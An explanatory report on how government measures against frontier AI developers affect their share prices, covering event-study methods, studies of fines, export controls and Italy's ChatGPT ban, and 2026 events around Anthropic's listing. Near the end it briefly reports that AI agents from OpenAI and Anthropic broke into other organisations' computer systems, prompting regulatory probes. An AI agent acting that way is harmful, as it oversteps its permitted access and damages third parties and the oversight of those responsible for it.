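# How regulatory actions against AI companies affect their markets and whether governments reverse them

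## What can governments do to an AI company, and how is the effect on its value measured?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments act against them mostly under laws older than the technology, such as those on consumer protection, data protection, public procurement and exports. Broadly, a regulatory action is any government measure aimed at a company or its product, from a letter with questions to an order to switch off a model. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take two of its models offline, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supplier.

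Investors try to judge within minutes what such a measure will cost the company, and economists estimate that cost from share prices. The measure may not last, since governments sometimes withdraw, narrow or trade away what they have imposed. The cost is hard to estimate separately from how long the measure is expected to last, because the share price on the day of a ban already includes investors' guess about the ban's duration.

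### The kinds of action, from mild to severe

The mildest measure is an information request, in which a regulator asks a company for documents or written answers, often without suspecting it of wrongdoing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, can order a group of companies to report on their business practices, and it uses the answers to study an industry. The burden on the company is the lawyers' time and the information it has to disclose.

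In an investigation, an agency that suspects a breach of the law gathers evidence for a possible case. It can compel documents and testimony. The company's legal costs rise, but investors usually care more about what the investigation may lead to.

Many investigations end in a fine or a consent order. A fine is a one-time payment. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts binding terms, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and it can burden the company more than the fine that comes with it. FTC orders commonly last twenty years. The agency has also used them to make companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. Having to delete a flagship model would cost a frontier AI developer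 far more than most fines.

A government can also stop buying from an AI company. An agency can cancel a contract or let it lapse, and the US government can go further by designating the company a supply chain risk, which bars it from some federal or military contracts on security grounds. The company can then lose private sales too, since contractors that sell to the same agencies may have to remove its product from their work.

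Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it provides controlled products or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. US rules also count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A chip maker can hold back a shipment while it waits for a licence, but a developer that serves a model over the internet may have no quick way to separate its customers and engineers by nationality. For that developer, a licence requirement can work as a ban until the licence arrives.

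The most severe measure is suspending a product. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and data protection authorities in EU countries can ban the processing of personal data that a chatbot depends on. Sales in the affected territory stop when the order takes effect.

This order ranks measures by how much of a business they can stop, but actual losses may not follow it. A suspension in one small country may cost a company less than losing a large defence contract, and an information request can alarm investors if they expect something worse to follow. Governments can also start with a severe measure.

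### How a measure ends

Once a measure is in force, it can be retracted, softened, settled or annulled; otherwise it stands. Suppose a government requires a licence for a developer's newest model. In a retraction, the government withdraws the requirement without getting anything in return. In a softening, it keeps the requirement but makes it narrower, later or weaker in practice, for example by exempting allied countries, postponing the start date or never enforcing the rule. In a settlement, it ends or reduces the requirement in exchange for money, undertakings or changes to the product, such as extra testing before release. In an annulment, a court strikes the requirement down.

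Most of the difficulty in classification comes from distinguishing retractions from settlements. The difference is whether the company gave something up, and both sides have reasons to describe that differently. Officials who withdraw a measure may call a modest promise from the company a major concession, while the company may say it had planned to do the same thing anyway. The classification therefore has to rest on what the company did or signed.

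A judge may suspend a measure while a lawsuit runs, and a higher court may restore it a few weeks later. The suspension gives the company relief but does not annul the measure, because the court has not yet decided whether the measure is lawful. One measure can also pass through several stages, as when a government softens a rule and a court later strikes down what remains. A consent order appears in both classifications because it settles an investigation and then binds the company as a measure in its own right.

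### Which developers have a share price

The effect of news on a company's value is far easier to study if the company is listed, because its share price changes throughout the trading day. Few frontier AI developers were listed before the middle of 2026. Google has traded since 2004, now through its parent company Alphabet. xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed in June, raising $75 billion. That was a record until Anthropic raised $81.3 billion five months later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

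Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). Some reports give larger figures for the money raised because they include a separate private sale of shares worth $26 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, put the total for Anthropic and its selling co-founders at $119.5 billion, including that sale and the extra shares that the banks could sell after trading began.

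OpenAI was still private in August 2026, when MSCI's *Private Company Insights* (2026) ranked it first among the most actively traded private companies, ahead of Anthropic.

The share prices of Alphabet and SpaceX are imperfect measures of what happens to their AI businesses. If AI made up a tenth of a group's value and a ban destroyed a fifth of that tenth, the group's share price would fall by only 2%, little more than an ordinary day's movement. AI could come to make up a smaller part of SpaceX's value if the company merges with the car maker Tesla. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that the two were close to a merger. Of the four developers, only Anthropic is both listed and devoted to AI models, and its shares had been listed for less than three weeks as of 6 December 2026.

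For earlier events, including the government's action against two Anthropic models in June 2026, researchers have to use pre-IPO prices. The most reliable is the price investors pay for new shares in a funding round. *Anthropic stock*, a page on the private-share marketplace Forge, records a round on 28 May 2026 that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. But a company raises money only a few times a year, so the rounds before and after a regulatory measure may be months apart, with much other news in between.

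Private sales of existing shares happen more often than funding rounds. In April 2026, buyers on secondary markets valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion, up from $380 billion in its February funding round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026). They valued OpenAI at about $880 billion, 3% above its last round. These prices are for small holdings that carry no board seat and may be impossible to resell. They also depend heavily on how many shares are for sale. The Next Web reported that Anthropic shares were scarce, while sellers of OpenAI shares outnumbered buyers five to one in the first quarter.

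Some tokens and futures contracts also track a private company's value, and they trade around the clock. Their weakness is low trading volume. CoinGecko's *Anthropic PreStocks*, a data page for one such token, showed a total supply worth about $3.7 million and less than $90,000 of trading in a day. Over the same 24 hours, the price ranged from $64.16 to $72.09, a gap of 12%.

Anthropic's listing allows a rough check on these substitutes. Nasdaq Private Market's *Anthropic Stock* gave an estimated price of $88.55 for 3 November 2026, about 7% above the IPO price and 9% below the first day's close. The estimate is a fair guide to the company's value, but it would be a poor way to detect a fall of three or four percent on a particular afternoon.

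### The event study

An event study estimates how news affected a share's price by comparing the share's return, or percentage change in price, with the return expected without the news. The difference is called the abnormal return. Economists have used the method since the 1930s, and it took its modern form in a 1969 study of stock splits by Eugene Fama and colleagues. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* describes the usual procedure.

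The researcher first fixes the event and the moment when investors learned of it. This is often harder than it looks, since an investigation may leak weeks before the agency confirms it. The next choice is an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event from which to learn how the share normally behaves. Studies cited in *Event Studies* use windows of 90, 100 and 250 days, and some leave a gap before the event so that rumours do not distort the estimate. From those days the researcher calculates two numbers. Beta (β) is the share's sensitivity to the market: with a β of 1.5, the share tends to move 1.5% when the market moves 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move at all. For the day of the event, the calculation is then:

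**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Suppose a share has an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.5. If the market falls 1% and the share falls 6% on the day a regulator announces a fine, the share's expected return given the market's fall is 0.05% − (1.5 × 1%), or −1.45%. Its abnormal return is the remaining −4.55%.

If the news took more than a day to spread, the researcher adds up the abnormal returns over an event window of several days to get a cumulative abnormal return. Finally, a significance test compares the result with the share's usual daily swings, because a 4.55% fall is much stronger evidence of an effect in a steady utility stock than in one that often moves 5% for no visible reason.

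So far, the result only describes how the price moved. To conclude that the event caused the movement, *Event Studies* requires that investors had not expected the event, that no other important news arrived in the same window, and that the model of normal returns is sound. Even then, the price movement may not show how much value the event ultimately created or destroyed. The chapter cites work by Ben-David and colleagues (2026) on corporate takeovers, in which the price reaction to the announcement had essentially no correlation with the value the deal later produced. A share price also measures value only to shareholders, so it may never reflect the harm to customers who lose access to a model.

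The effect is harder to measure for AI companies because news about one developer often moves the share prices of others, and with them the index that is supposed to represent normal conditions. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) uses the chip maker Intel as an example. When Intel announced a serious manufacturing delay in July 2020, its shares fell and those of its competitor AMD rose. AMD's rise would have lifted any industry index that included it, making Intel's expected return too high and its abnormal loss look larger than it was. An index can also hide part of a gain. When US regulators approved an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen in June 2021, shares of Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose as well, so an index containing Lilly would have understated Biogen's gain.

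A ban on one AI model could distort the benchmark in either direction. If customers switch to rivals, the rivals' shares rise and the study overstates the damage. If investors conclude that the same rule will soon hit every developer, the whole sector falls and the study understates it. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving the affected competitors out of the index, using the broad market alone as the benchmark, or examining prices within the day. Each option still requires judgement about which companies the news affected.

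### A worked case: 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal regulation of frontier AI, and the company's shares rose sharply. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) linked the two events. The day is a good test of how far an event study can support the claim that investors welcome regulation.

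Measuring the effect starts with the stock's actual return, and press reports disagree about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) stated that the stock had closed at $102.32, but the article is time-stamped 1:27 pm in New York, more than two and a half hours before the exchange closes. The outlet's evening report, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), and Xinhua both gave a rise of 15.86%, which AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) rounded to 15.9%. A Korean market report, 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026), gave a closing price of $106.45 and a volume of 335.5 million shares, compared with 144.6 million in the early EconoTimes article.

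The rise of about 11% was measured mid-session, and the full-day return was 15.86%. The two reports can be reconciled because the price and percentage in each imply the same previous close of about $91.9. A proper study would avoid such conflicts by taking closing prices from the exchange's own record.

The calculation also needs the market's return. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% that day and the S&P 500 rose 0.65%. The remaining inputs are α and β, and Anthropic has no usable value for either because its shares had traded on only six days before 30 November. Those six days yield five close-to-close daily returns, while standard estimation windows contain 18 to 50 times as many.

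This rough calculation assumes that the market typically moves 2% a day and that Anthropic's own news moves its share price by a further 7%, which is consistent with its first weeks. The 95% margin of error around β would then be about ±0.4 with 250 days of data and about ±5.6 with five. With five days of data, an estimated β of 1.5 would be compatible with a share that moves seven times as much as the market or one that moves strongly against it. On a day when the market gains 1.45%, this uncertainty alone would change the expected return by up to about eight percentage points in either direction. The estimate of α would be no better.

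Anthropic's early trading gives little reason to trust any single valuation. Its shares missed a broad rally in AI stocks on 23 November, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). The next day they fell 6.5% to close at $81.91, below the $83 offering price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), written while the shares were still falling, found no clear cause.

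For a new listing, researchers can assume that α is zero and β is one, which makes the expected return equal to the market's. This gives an abnormal return of 15.86% − 1.45%, or 14.4%. With a β of 3, it would be 11.5%. The market could explain the entire rise only if β were about 11, which is implausibly high. The Nasdaq Composite is also a flawed benchmark because it covers nearly all shares on that exchange, including Anthropic's. Measured against the S&P 500, the abnormal return is 15.2%. The missing β therefore makes the size of the abnormal return uncertain, but not its direction.

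Its meaning is less clear, because the shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, 27 November, while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). By the same simple method, that is an abnormal return of 8.7% one session before the essay. Over the two days, the stock climbed almost 29% from close to its offering price. 정 named bargain buying after the previous week's slump as a likely contributor.

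There was plenty of other news. The essay also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as humans intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) both led with the delay, and Nolan's headline also mentioned the jump in the shares. AP's closing report mentioned the delay but not the call for regulation. On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which 정 mentioned in connection with a surge in cybersecurity stocks. Alphabet rose more than 7% after the investment bank Jefferies praised one of its models, and memory and data storage companies rallied too.

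An event study produces one number for all of this news, the daily return, so it cannot separate the effect of each item. A delay to the next product might well have lowered the share price on its own, in which case something else raised the price by more than 14%. Or investors may have liked the delay and ignored the proposals.

Intraday prices provide slightly more information. *Anthropic股价上涨8.85% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese news flash from 每日经济新闻, gives the share price ten minutes after trading began, and the other reports give later prices.

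| Time in New York | Price | Rise since previous close | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 am (opening) | $96.63 | 5.2% | EconoTimes |
| 9:40 am | $100.02 | 8.85% | 每日经济新闻 |
| 1:27 pm | $102.32 | 11.4% | EconoTimes |
| 4:00 pm (close) | $106.45 | 15.86% | 정 |

Ten minutes into trading, more than half of the day's gain had already occurred. The essay could explain that part only if it was published beforehand, so a careful study would have to establish the minute of publication. Another 4.5 points came after 1:27 pm, although Nitzberg's article on the call for regulation had been online since 11:44 am. Investors can take hours to digest a long essay, but a general rally would explain such a late gain at least as well.

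No government did anything to Anthropic that day. Amodei proposed rules, including one that would let the government block dangerous models, and EconoTimes found no federal bill based on his plan. The rise suggests that investors were willing to pay much more for Anthropic at the end of the day than at the start, but it is very weak evidence of how they would react to an actual regulatory measure.

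### How expected reversal shrinks a fall

Investors set a price based on what they expect to happen, including the chance that the government will change course. The price change would therefore be ambiguous even in a perfect event study, with years of data and no competing news.

Suppose a government bans a company's main product. If the ban is permanent, the company loses 20% of its value. If the government lifts it soon, the company loses only 2%, for the interrupted sales and some customers who do not return. Investors see a 25% chance that the ban is permanent. The share should then fall by the average of the two losses, each weighted by its probability:

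**0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 5% + 1.5% = 6.5%**

The observed fall in value is less than a third of what a lasting ban would cost the company. The fall alone is not enough to infer what investors believed, because very different beliefs could produce the same fall.

| Loss if the measure is permanent | Loss if it is brief | Chance that it is permanent | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 2% | 10% | 6.5% |
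| 20% | 2% | 25% | 6.5% |
| 11% | 2% | 50% | 6.5% |
| 6.5% | – | 100% | 6.5% |

In the top row, investors face a measure that would destroy almost half the company's value, but they are fairly confident that the government will lift it. In the bottom row, they expect a moderate burden to be permanent. A small fall in value can therefore mean that the measure is harmless or that investors expect the government to reverse it.

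The fall is smaller still if investors expected the action. *Event Studies* explains that the abnormal return captures only the part of an event that came as a surprise. If investors had already seen a 40% chance of the ban in the example, the share would have lost 2.6% before the announcement and only about 4% when it came. This matters especially for measures that follow a long public dispute, where most of the loss may fall outside the event window.

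Later news can help separate the explanations. If the government quickly lifts the ban in the example, the company's value rises from 93.5% of its original level to 98%, a gain of 4.8% for shareholders. If it becomes clear that the ban will stay, the value falls to 80%, a further loss of 14.4%. For a company under the moderate but certain burden in the bottom row, confirmation that the burden will stay would hardly change its value, because investors never expected a reversal.

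## What have past investigations, fines and bans done to share prices?

Averaging over many cases reduces the problem of competing news seen on 30 November 2026, because unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out. The best evidence comes from cases of accounting fraud and the mis-selling of financial products, because regulators have punished these often enough to make such averages possible. Research on technology rules and AI is newer and covers fewer events.

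### Accounting fraud in the United States

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 companies that the US government pursued for misstating their accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Department of Justice brought the cases, which began between 1978 and 2002. The cases lasted more than four years on average, so measuring returns over a single short period would have missed most of the news. The study therefore measured the one-day abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the market's, on each date when investors learned something new.

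| News | Dates with price data | Average abnormal return | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble, such as a correction of past accounts | 328 | −25.2% | −17.6% |
| Company discloses an informal inquiry | 73 | −15.8% | −8.8% |
| Company discloses a formal investigation | 157 | −13.7% | −10.7% |
| Government first makes its case public | 256 | −9.6% | −3.4% |
| Government announces the resolution | 194 | −4.9% | −2.3% |

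The largest falls came before the government had taken any public action. Investors were reacting to the discovery that the accounts were wrong, and only partly to the prospect of punishment. An informal inquiry cost shareholders about as much as a formal investigation. The average losses are much larger than the median losses because a minority of companies collapsed.

The companies lost 38% of their market value on average over all the dates in a case. Karpoff and colleagues split this loss into three parts. They estimated how far the false accounts had inflated the share price, since that value was never real, and then the legal penalties, including settlements with investors who sued. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning the fall in future profits that investors expect when customers, suppliers and lenders offer a company worse terms.

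For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth came out. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the additional loss and lost reputation for $2.71. Fines and lawsuits made up about 9% of the total loss, and lost reputation two thirds.

The reputational figure is what remains after subtracting the other two estimates, so it includes any cost they miss. The sample is a more serious problem for predicting the effect of a new investigation. It contains only investigations that led to charges, because the SEC does not report the cases it drops. Share prices may have fallen less in cases where the evidence was weak from the start, so the averages may overstate the effect of a typical investigation. They also understate losses in another way, because many of the worst-hit companies left the stock exchange during their case and their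 later losses are not counted.

### Why harm to customers costs more

Until about 2011, British regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty in one statement. This suits an event study much better. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 such statements from 2001 to 2011. They removed cases against individuals and unlisted companies, and cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or other news about the company came out at the same time, which left 40.

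From the day before the announcement to the day after, the companies' shares lost on average 1.68% more than the market's movement would explain. Fines and compensation together came to 0.27% of the companies' market value, and the remaining 1.41% is the reputational loss. According to the study's abstract, the reputational loss is nearly nine times the fines. It is about five times the fines and compensation combined, based on the study's averages.

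The average fall came from the 26 cases in which the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or publishing important information late. Shares in those cases fell 2.62% on average. In the other 14, the victims were third parties who did not trade with the company, as when a bank neglected its checks against money laundering. Those shares rose 0.24% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

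Fines cannot explain the difference, since they were slightly larger in the third-party cases. Armour and colleagues attribute it to what the news reveals to the people a company depends on. Customers who learn that a bank cheated other customers have reason to leave or demand better terms, but they have little reason to do either if they learn that it filed faulty reports to the regulator. A VoxEU column on the study concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

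Another possible explanation is that shares fall because the company loses the profits from the misconduct it has to stop. If this were the main cause, shares should have fallen further in cases where the misconduct clearly brought in money, such as mis-selling, than in cases of lax data security. Armour and colleagues found no such difference, although 26 cases is a small sample for this test.

The overall result is also somewhat sensitive to which cases are included. When the researchers put back most of the cases they had excluded, for a total of 80, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests. Of the original 40 companies, 29 were financial firms, which depend unusually heavily on trust. Armour and colleagues mention a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017), which found smaller reputational losses,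 possibly because it included less serious cases.

The distinction between harming customers and harming third parties would apply to AI developers too. If a developer leaks its business customers' confidential files, those customers have a reason to leave. Training a model on pirated books harms writers instead, and the developer's customers may not care, so the cost to shareholders could be close to the expected damages.

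### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

Facebook's privacy case doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the company had mishandled its users' data but earned its revenue from advertisers. In July 2019 it agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time.

Investors already knew roughly how large the fine would be. On 24 April, Facebook announced that it had set aside $3 billion and that the total might reach $5 billion, and the next day its shares rose by almost 6%. They rose by nearly 2% on 12 July, when the press reported that the FTC had approved the settlement. The April rise is weak evidence of the fine's effect because Facebook had published strong quarterly results at the same time. There was less other news in July, but a 2% move was not unusual for the share. The safest reading is that a fine of less than 1% of the company's market value, announced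 months in advance, did no visible damage to the share price.

Facebook's shares had fallen more than a year earlier, after newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. On 19 March 2018, the first trading day after the reports, the shares lost almost 7%. As in the accounting cases, the revelation cost shareholders far more than the penalty, erasing about $36 billion, seven times the eventual fine. But advertisers kept buying, and by July 2019 the shares were above their price from before the scandal.

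### Rules made in advance and export controls

Unlike a fine for past conduct, a new rule can restrict a business for as long as it stays in force. *Comparative Impacts of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Regulation in Digital Markets* (Arai, 2025) compared the two approaches for digital platforms, such as app stores and online marketplaces. Rules made in advance cost the affected businesses 10% to 20% of their value each time the rules became final or the government named the companies they covered. The effects of enforcing competition law after the fact varied from case to case. Arai concluded that rules made in advance are more costly overall.

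An effect of 10% to 20% per event is hard to accept without confirmation from other studies. Platform rules usually go through a long public process, and investors can often guess which companies the government will name, so share prices should reflect most of the cost before the final step. If the final step still moved prices that much, investors must have seriously doubted that the rules would come, or other news must have contributed.

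US export controls provide a larger sample. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies to which American firms may not sell certain products without a licence. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied how the shares of 156 US suppliers reacted when the department added their Chinese customers to these lists, using 250 such events between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% relative to what a standard model of returns predicted, mostly in the first few days.

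These suppliers had done nothing wrong, so the fall reflects expected lost business rather than damage to their reputations. Chinese companies made up about 9% of their customers. The suppliers' revenue later fell 8.6% relative to similar firms, and they did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, even though those sales were still legal, perhaps because they feared that these customers would pass on the goods or be listed themselves.

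Crosignani and colleagues put the combined loss in market value at $130 billion. This is a rough total, the average supplier's loss of $857 million multiplied by 156, and it measures the loss after only 20 days. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli (2025), in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, studied the effect of the controls on US mutual funds, which sold the affected shares. The suppliers' share prices later recovered. The paper gives two possible reasons, and the recovery alone does not show which is correct. The funds' selling may have pushed prices too low, in which case the first fall exaggerated the damage. Or investors may have demanded a higher return for holding riskier shares, in which case the damage was real and the later gains compensated them for the risk.

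A frontier AI developer could lose much more than these suppliers did, since a licence requirement can amount to a ban on its product.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service on 28 April after making changes. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on Italian companies that might use such tools.

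A study of Italy's ChatGPT ban matched each of 228 listed Italian companies with one elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industry. It separated industries whose work ChatGPT could do or assist, mainly information and professional services, from the rest. During the four-week ban, shares in the exposed Italian companies fell about 9% relative to those in other Italian companies, after adjusting for the same difference among the European matches. Smaller and younger companies did worse. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly, perhaps because established companies gained some protection from new competitors.

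One company in the study came closer to being an AI supplier. Six weeks before the ban, Expert.AI, a Milan-listed software firm, had announced a product built partly on GPT technology. Its shares fell about 8% on the day of the ban. A one-day fall in a small company's shares may have had other causes, but a firm that sells a product based on another developer's model has reason to fear a ban on that developer.

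The 9% estimate is surprisingly large for the temporary loss of a chatbot that had existed for four months. Many users could also get around the block. Bertomeu and colleagues cite research by Kreitmer and Raschky (2023), which found that Italian programmers' output recovered within days as more people looked for ways to disguise their location. A portfolio that bet on the exposed Italian companies and against the others lost only 1.5% in the first three days, compared with 5.5% over the whole ban. Other news is more likely to have affected the result over the longer period.

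The researchers tested some alternative explanations. The result held when they used only British companies for comparison, which matters because investors might have expected France, Germany or Spain to follow Italy's example. The exposed companies were also not unusually weak in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's worsened its outlook for Italy's government debt. This makes it less likely that they simply suffer more from any bad news about Italy.

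The exposed shares did not recover notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned to Italy. If investors had feared a permanent ban, the shares should have jumped when it ended. If investors had expected a quick return, as press reports suggested within a week, the shares should not have fallen so far in the first place. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban left lasting doubts about how Europe would regulate AI. That would fit both the fall and the lack of recovery, but so would a cause unrelated to the ban.

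### Opportunity, regulatory risk and privacy fines

Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much of the discussion on companies' conference calls with financial analysts concerned AI. This measure covers both makers and users of AI. Shen sorted companies into five groups by this measure and compared the top group with the bottom one in the ten trading days after major events.

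After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the companies that talked most about AI did 1.49% better than those that talked least. After President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, they did 1.84% worse. This gap was smaller when Shen left out large companies, which suggests investors expected regulation to fall mainly on established companies. The elections of Trump in 2016 and Biden in 2020 produced no significant gap.

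The result for the executive order is based on one event. The window starts the day after, so it excludes any immediate reaction and includes two weeks of other AI news. Still, an effect of less than 2% is plausible for an order that mostly assigned work to other agencies and banned no product.

Shen also argues that regulatory risk affects share prices even when governments take no action. Between 2009 and 2024, large companies with high AI exposure earned returns 0.7 to 1 percentage points a month higher than standard models predict. Shen interprets this as compensation for the risk of regulation. Investors who demand such compensation pay less for the same expected profits, so share prices would be permanently lower even before any government acts, and an event study could not detect this discount. A simpler explanation is that large AI companies did better than investors had expected.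 Expected returns calculated from option prices supported Shen's interpretation, but another statistical method gave mostly insignificant results.

*Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) studied share prices from five days before to five days after 31 fines of at least €450,000, imposed under EU and British data protection rules between 2020 and 2022. Only three of the companies had statistically significant losses, and larger fines did not lead to larger falls. The researchers concluded that investors treat such fines as a cost of doing business.

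Despite the title, few of the cases have much to do with AI. The companies include the fashion chain H&M, the supermarket group Carrefour and British Airways, whose offence was failing to protect customer data from hackers. Google and Meta are on the list for breaching privacy law, not for anything their AI models did.

The test was also too weak to support the conclusion. When the Irish regulator fined Meta €405 million in September 2022, the estimated abnormal return was a gain of about 10%, with a margin of error of roughly 24 percentage points either way. The fine was about a thousandth of Meta's market value, so shareholders could have lost many times the fine without the study detecting it. The simple average of all 31 estimates is a loss of about 2%, similar to the British result for harm to customers, but the estimates vary so much that this could be chance.

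Méndez-Suárez and colleagues also cite a study of Facebook by Foecking and colleagues (2021), which found that news of data breaches between 2016 and 2019 had no significant effect on the share price. However, an average over several breaches can hide a large fall on a single day, such as 19 March 2018.

### How far the results carry over to AI developers

In the accounting, British and Facebook cases, the fine explains little of what shareholders lost. The first news of a problem usually does more damage than the final penalty, and the damage is greatest when customers have a reason to leave. Companies can also lose customers without any misconduct, as the export controls show. There is no agreed figure for a typical loss. Estimates range from no detectable effect for harm to third parties to 38% for accounting fraud, and they cover periods from one day to several years.

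The ratio of reputational loss to fines in the accounting cases is not a sound basis for estimating an AI developer's losses, because accounting fraud destroys trust in the figures investors use to value a company. When a government restricts a model on national security grounds, investors may learn nothing bad about how the developer treats its customers, and the restriction could even advertise how capable the model is. Investors then need to estimate how much revenue the restriction blocks, for how long, and whether customers will want a second supplier in case it happens again.

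The samples also consist mostly of measures that governments carried through. The British cases all ended in a public sanction, and the American ones in charges. Italy's ban is the only measure whose lifting researchers could track in share prices, and they tracked only the shares of companies that might use the banned product.

Researchers cannot simply repeat these studies for frontier AI because so few developers are listed. The Italian study could compare each company with a similar one abroad, but Anthropic has no listed equivalent.

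Averaging also cannot remove the noise when there are only a handful of events. If Anthropic's own news moves its share price by 7% on a typical day, as in the rough calculation for 30 November, the typical move over three days is about 12%. That would hide a fall of 2.6%, the British average for harm to customers or investors. Researchers would need more than 80 measures against companies with equally volatile shares to distinguish an average fall of that size from chance. A fall of 25% or more would stand out in a single case if no other important news came out in the same three days.

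## How have investors reacted to probes and new rules aimed at frontier AI developers?

In the autumn of 2026, regulators in Washington and Brussels demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs and using websites. By early December neither regulator had brought a case or imposed a fine, so investors could react only to the possibility of regulatory action. For most of this period, neither company had listed shares that investors could sell.

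| Date in 2026 | News | Closest available price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | FTC confirms its probe | Shares of large investors in the developers |
| 14 October | Press reports EU information requests | Shares of large investors |
| Mid-October | FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Shares of large investors |
| 26 October | FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | Prediction markets |
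| 5 November | AI stocks fall sharply after the US midterm elections | Stock indexes |
| 4 December | Press reports planned EU probes | Anthropic's own shares |

### A request to listed companies in 2025

Investors' reaction to an earlier FTC action is easier to measure because it involved companies with actively traded shares. On 11 September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders were part of an industry study and contained no accusations of lawbreaking.

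On the day of the information request, Alphabet's shares rose about 0.5% and Meta's fell about 0.1%, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 0.7%. If both shares normally move in line with the index, their abnormal returns were about −0.2% and −0.9%. Shares like these move that much on most days for no visible reason. Alphabet gained almost 5% over the next two trading days, but it was still benefiting from a court ruling earlier that month that let it keep its Chrome browser. The request did no measurable damage to either share price, as one would expect from a regulator's mildest measure.

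### The FTC probe of September 2026

The probe that became public on 30 September 2026 was more serious, since the FTC suspected possible breaches of consumer protection law. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says the New York Post reported it first and an FTC official then confirmed it. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had helped OpenAI examine one of the break-ins. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* is time-stamped 11:07 am in New York, so the confirmation came during trading hours. The FTC had opened the probe that summer, months before investors learned of it.

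Deutscher (2026), citing the New York Times, reported in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* that the FTC planned to examine whether the companies had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and probably whether runaway agents had harmed consumers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under the law it normally applies to such conduct. The usual outcome is a consent order, with fines if the company later violates it. The main risk to investors was therefore binding terms on how the companies build and sell their models.

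Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded on 30 September. The obvious substitutes are shares in Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, and in Amazon and Alphabet, which own parts of Anthropic. Neither CBS News nor Deutscher reported any movement in these shares, and even exact prices would be weak evidence of how investors reacted.

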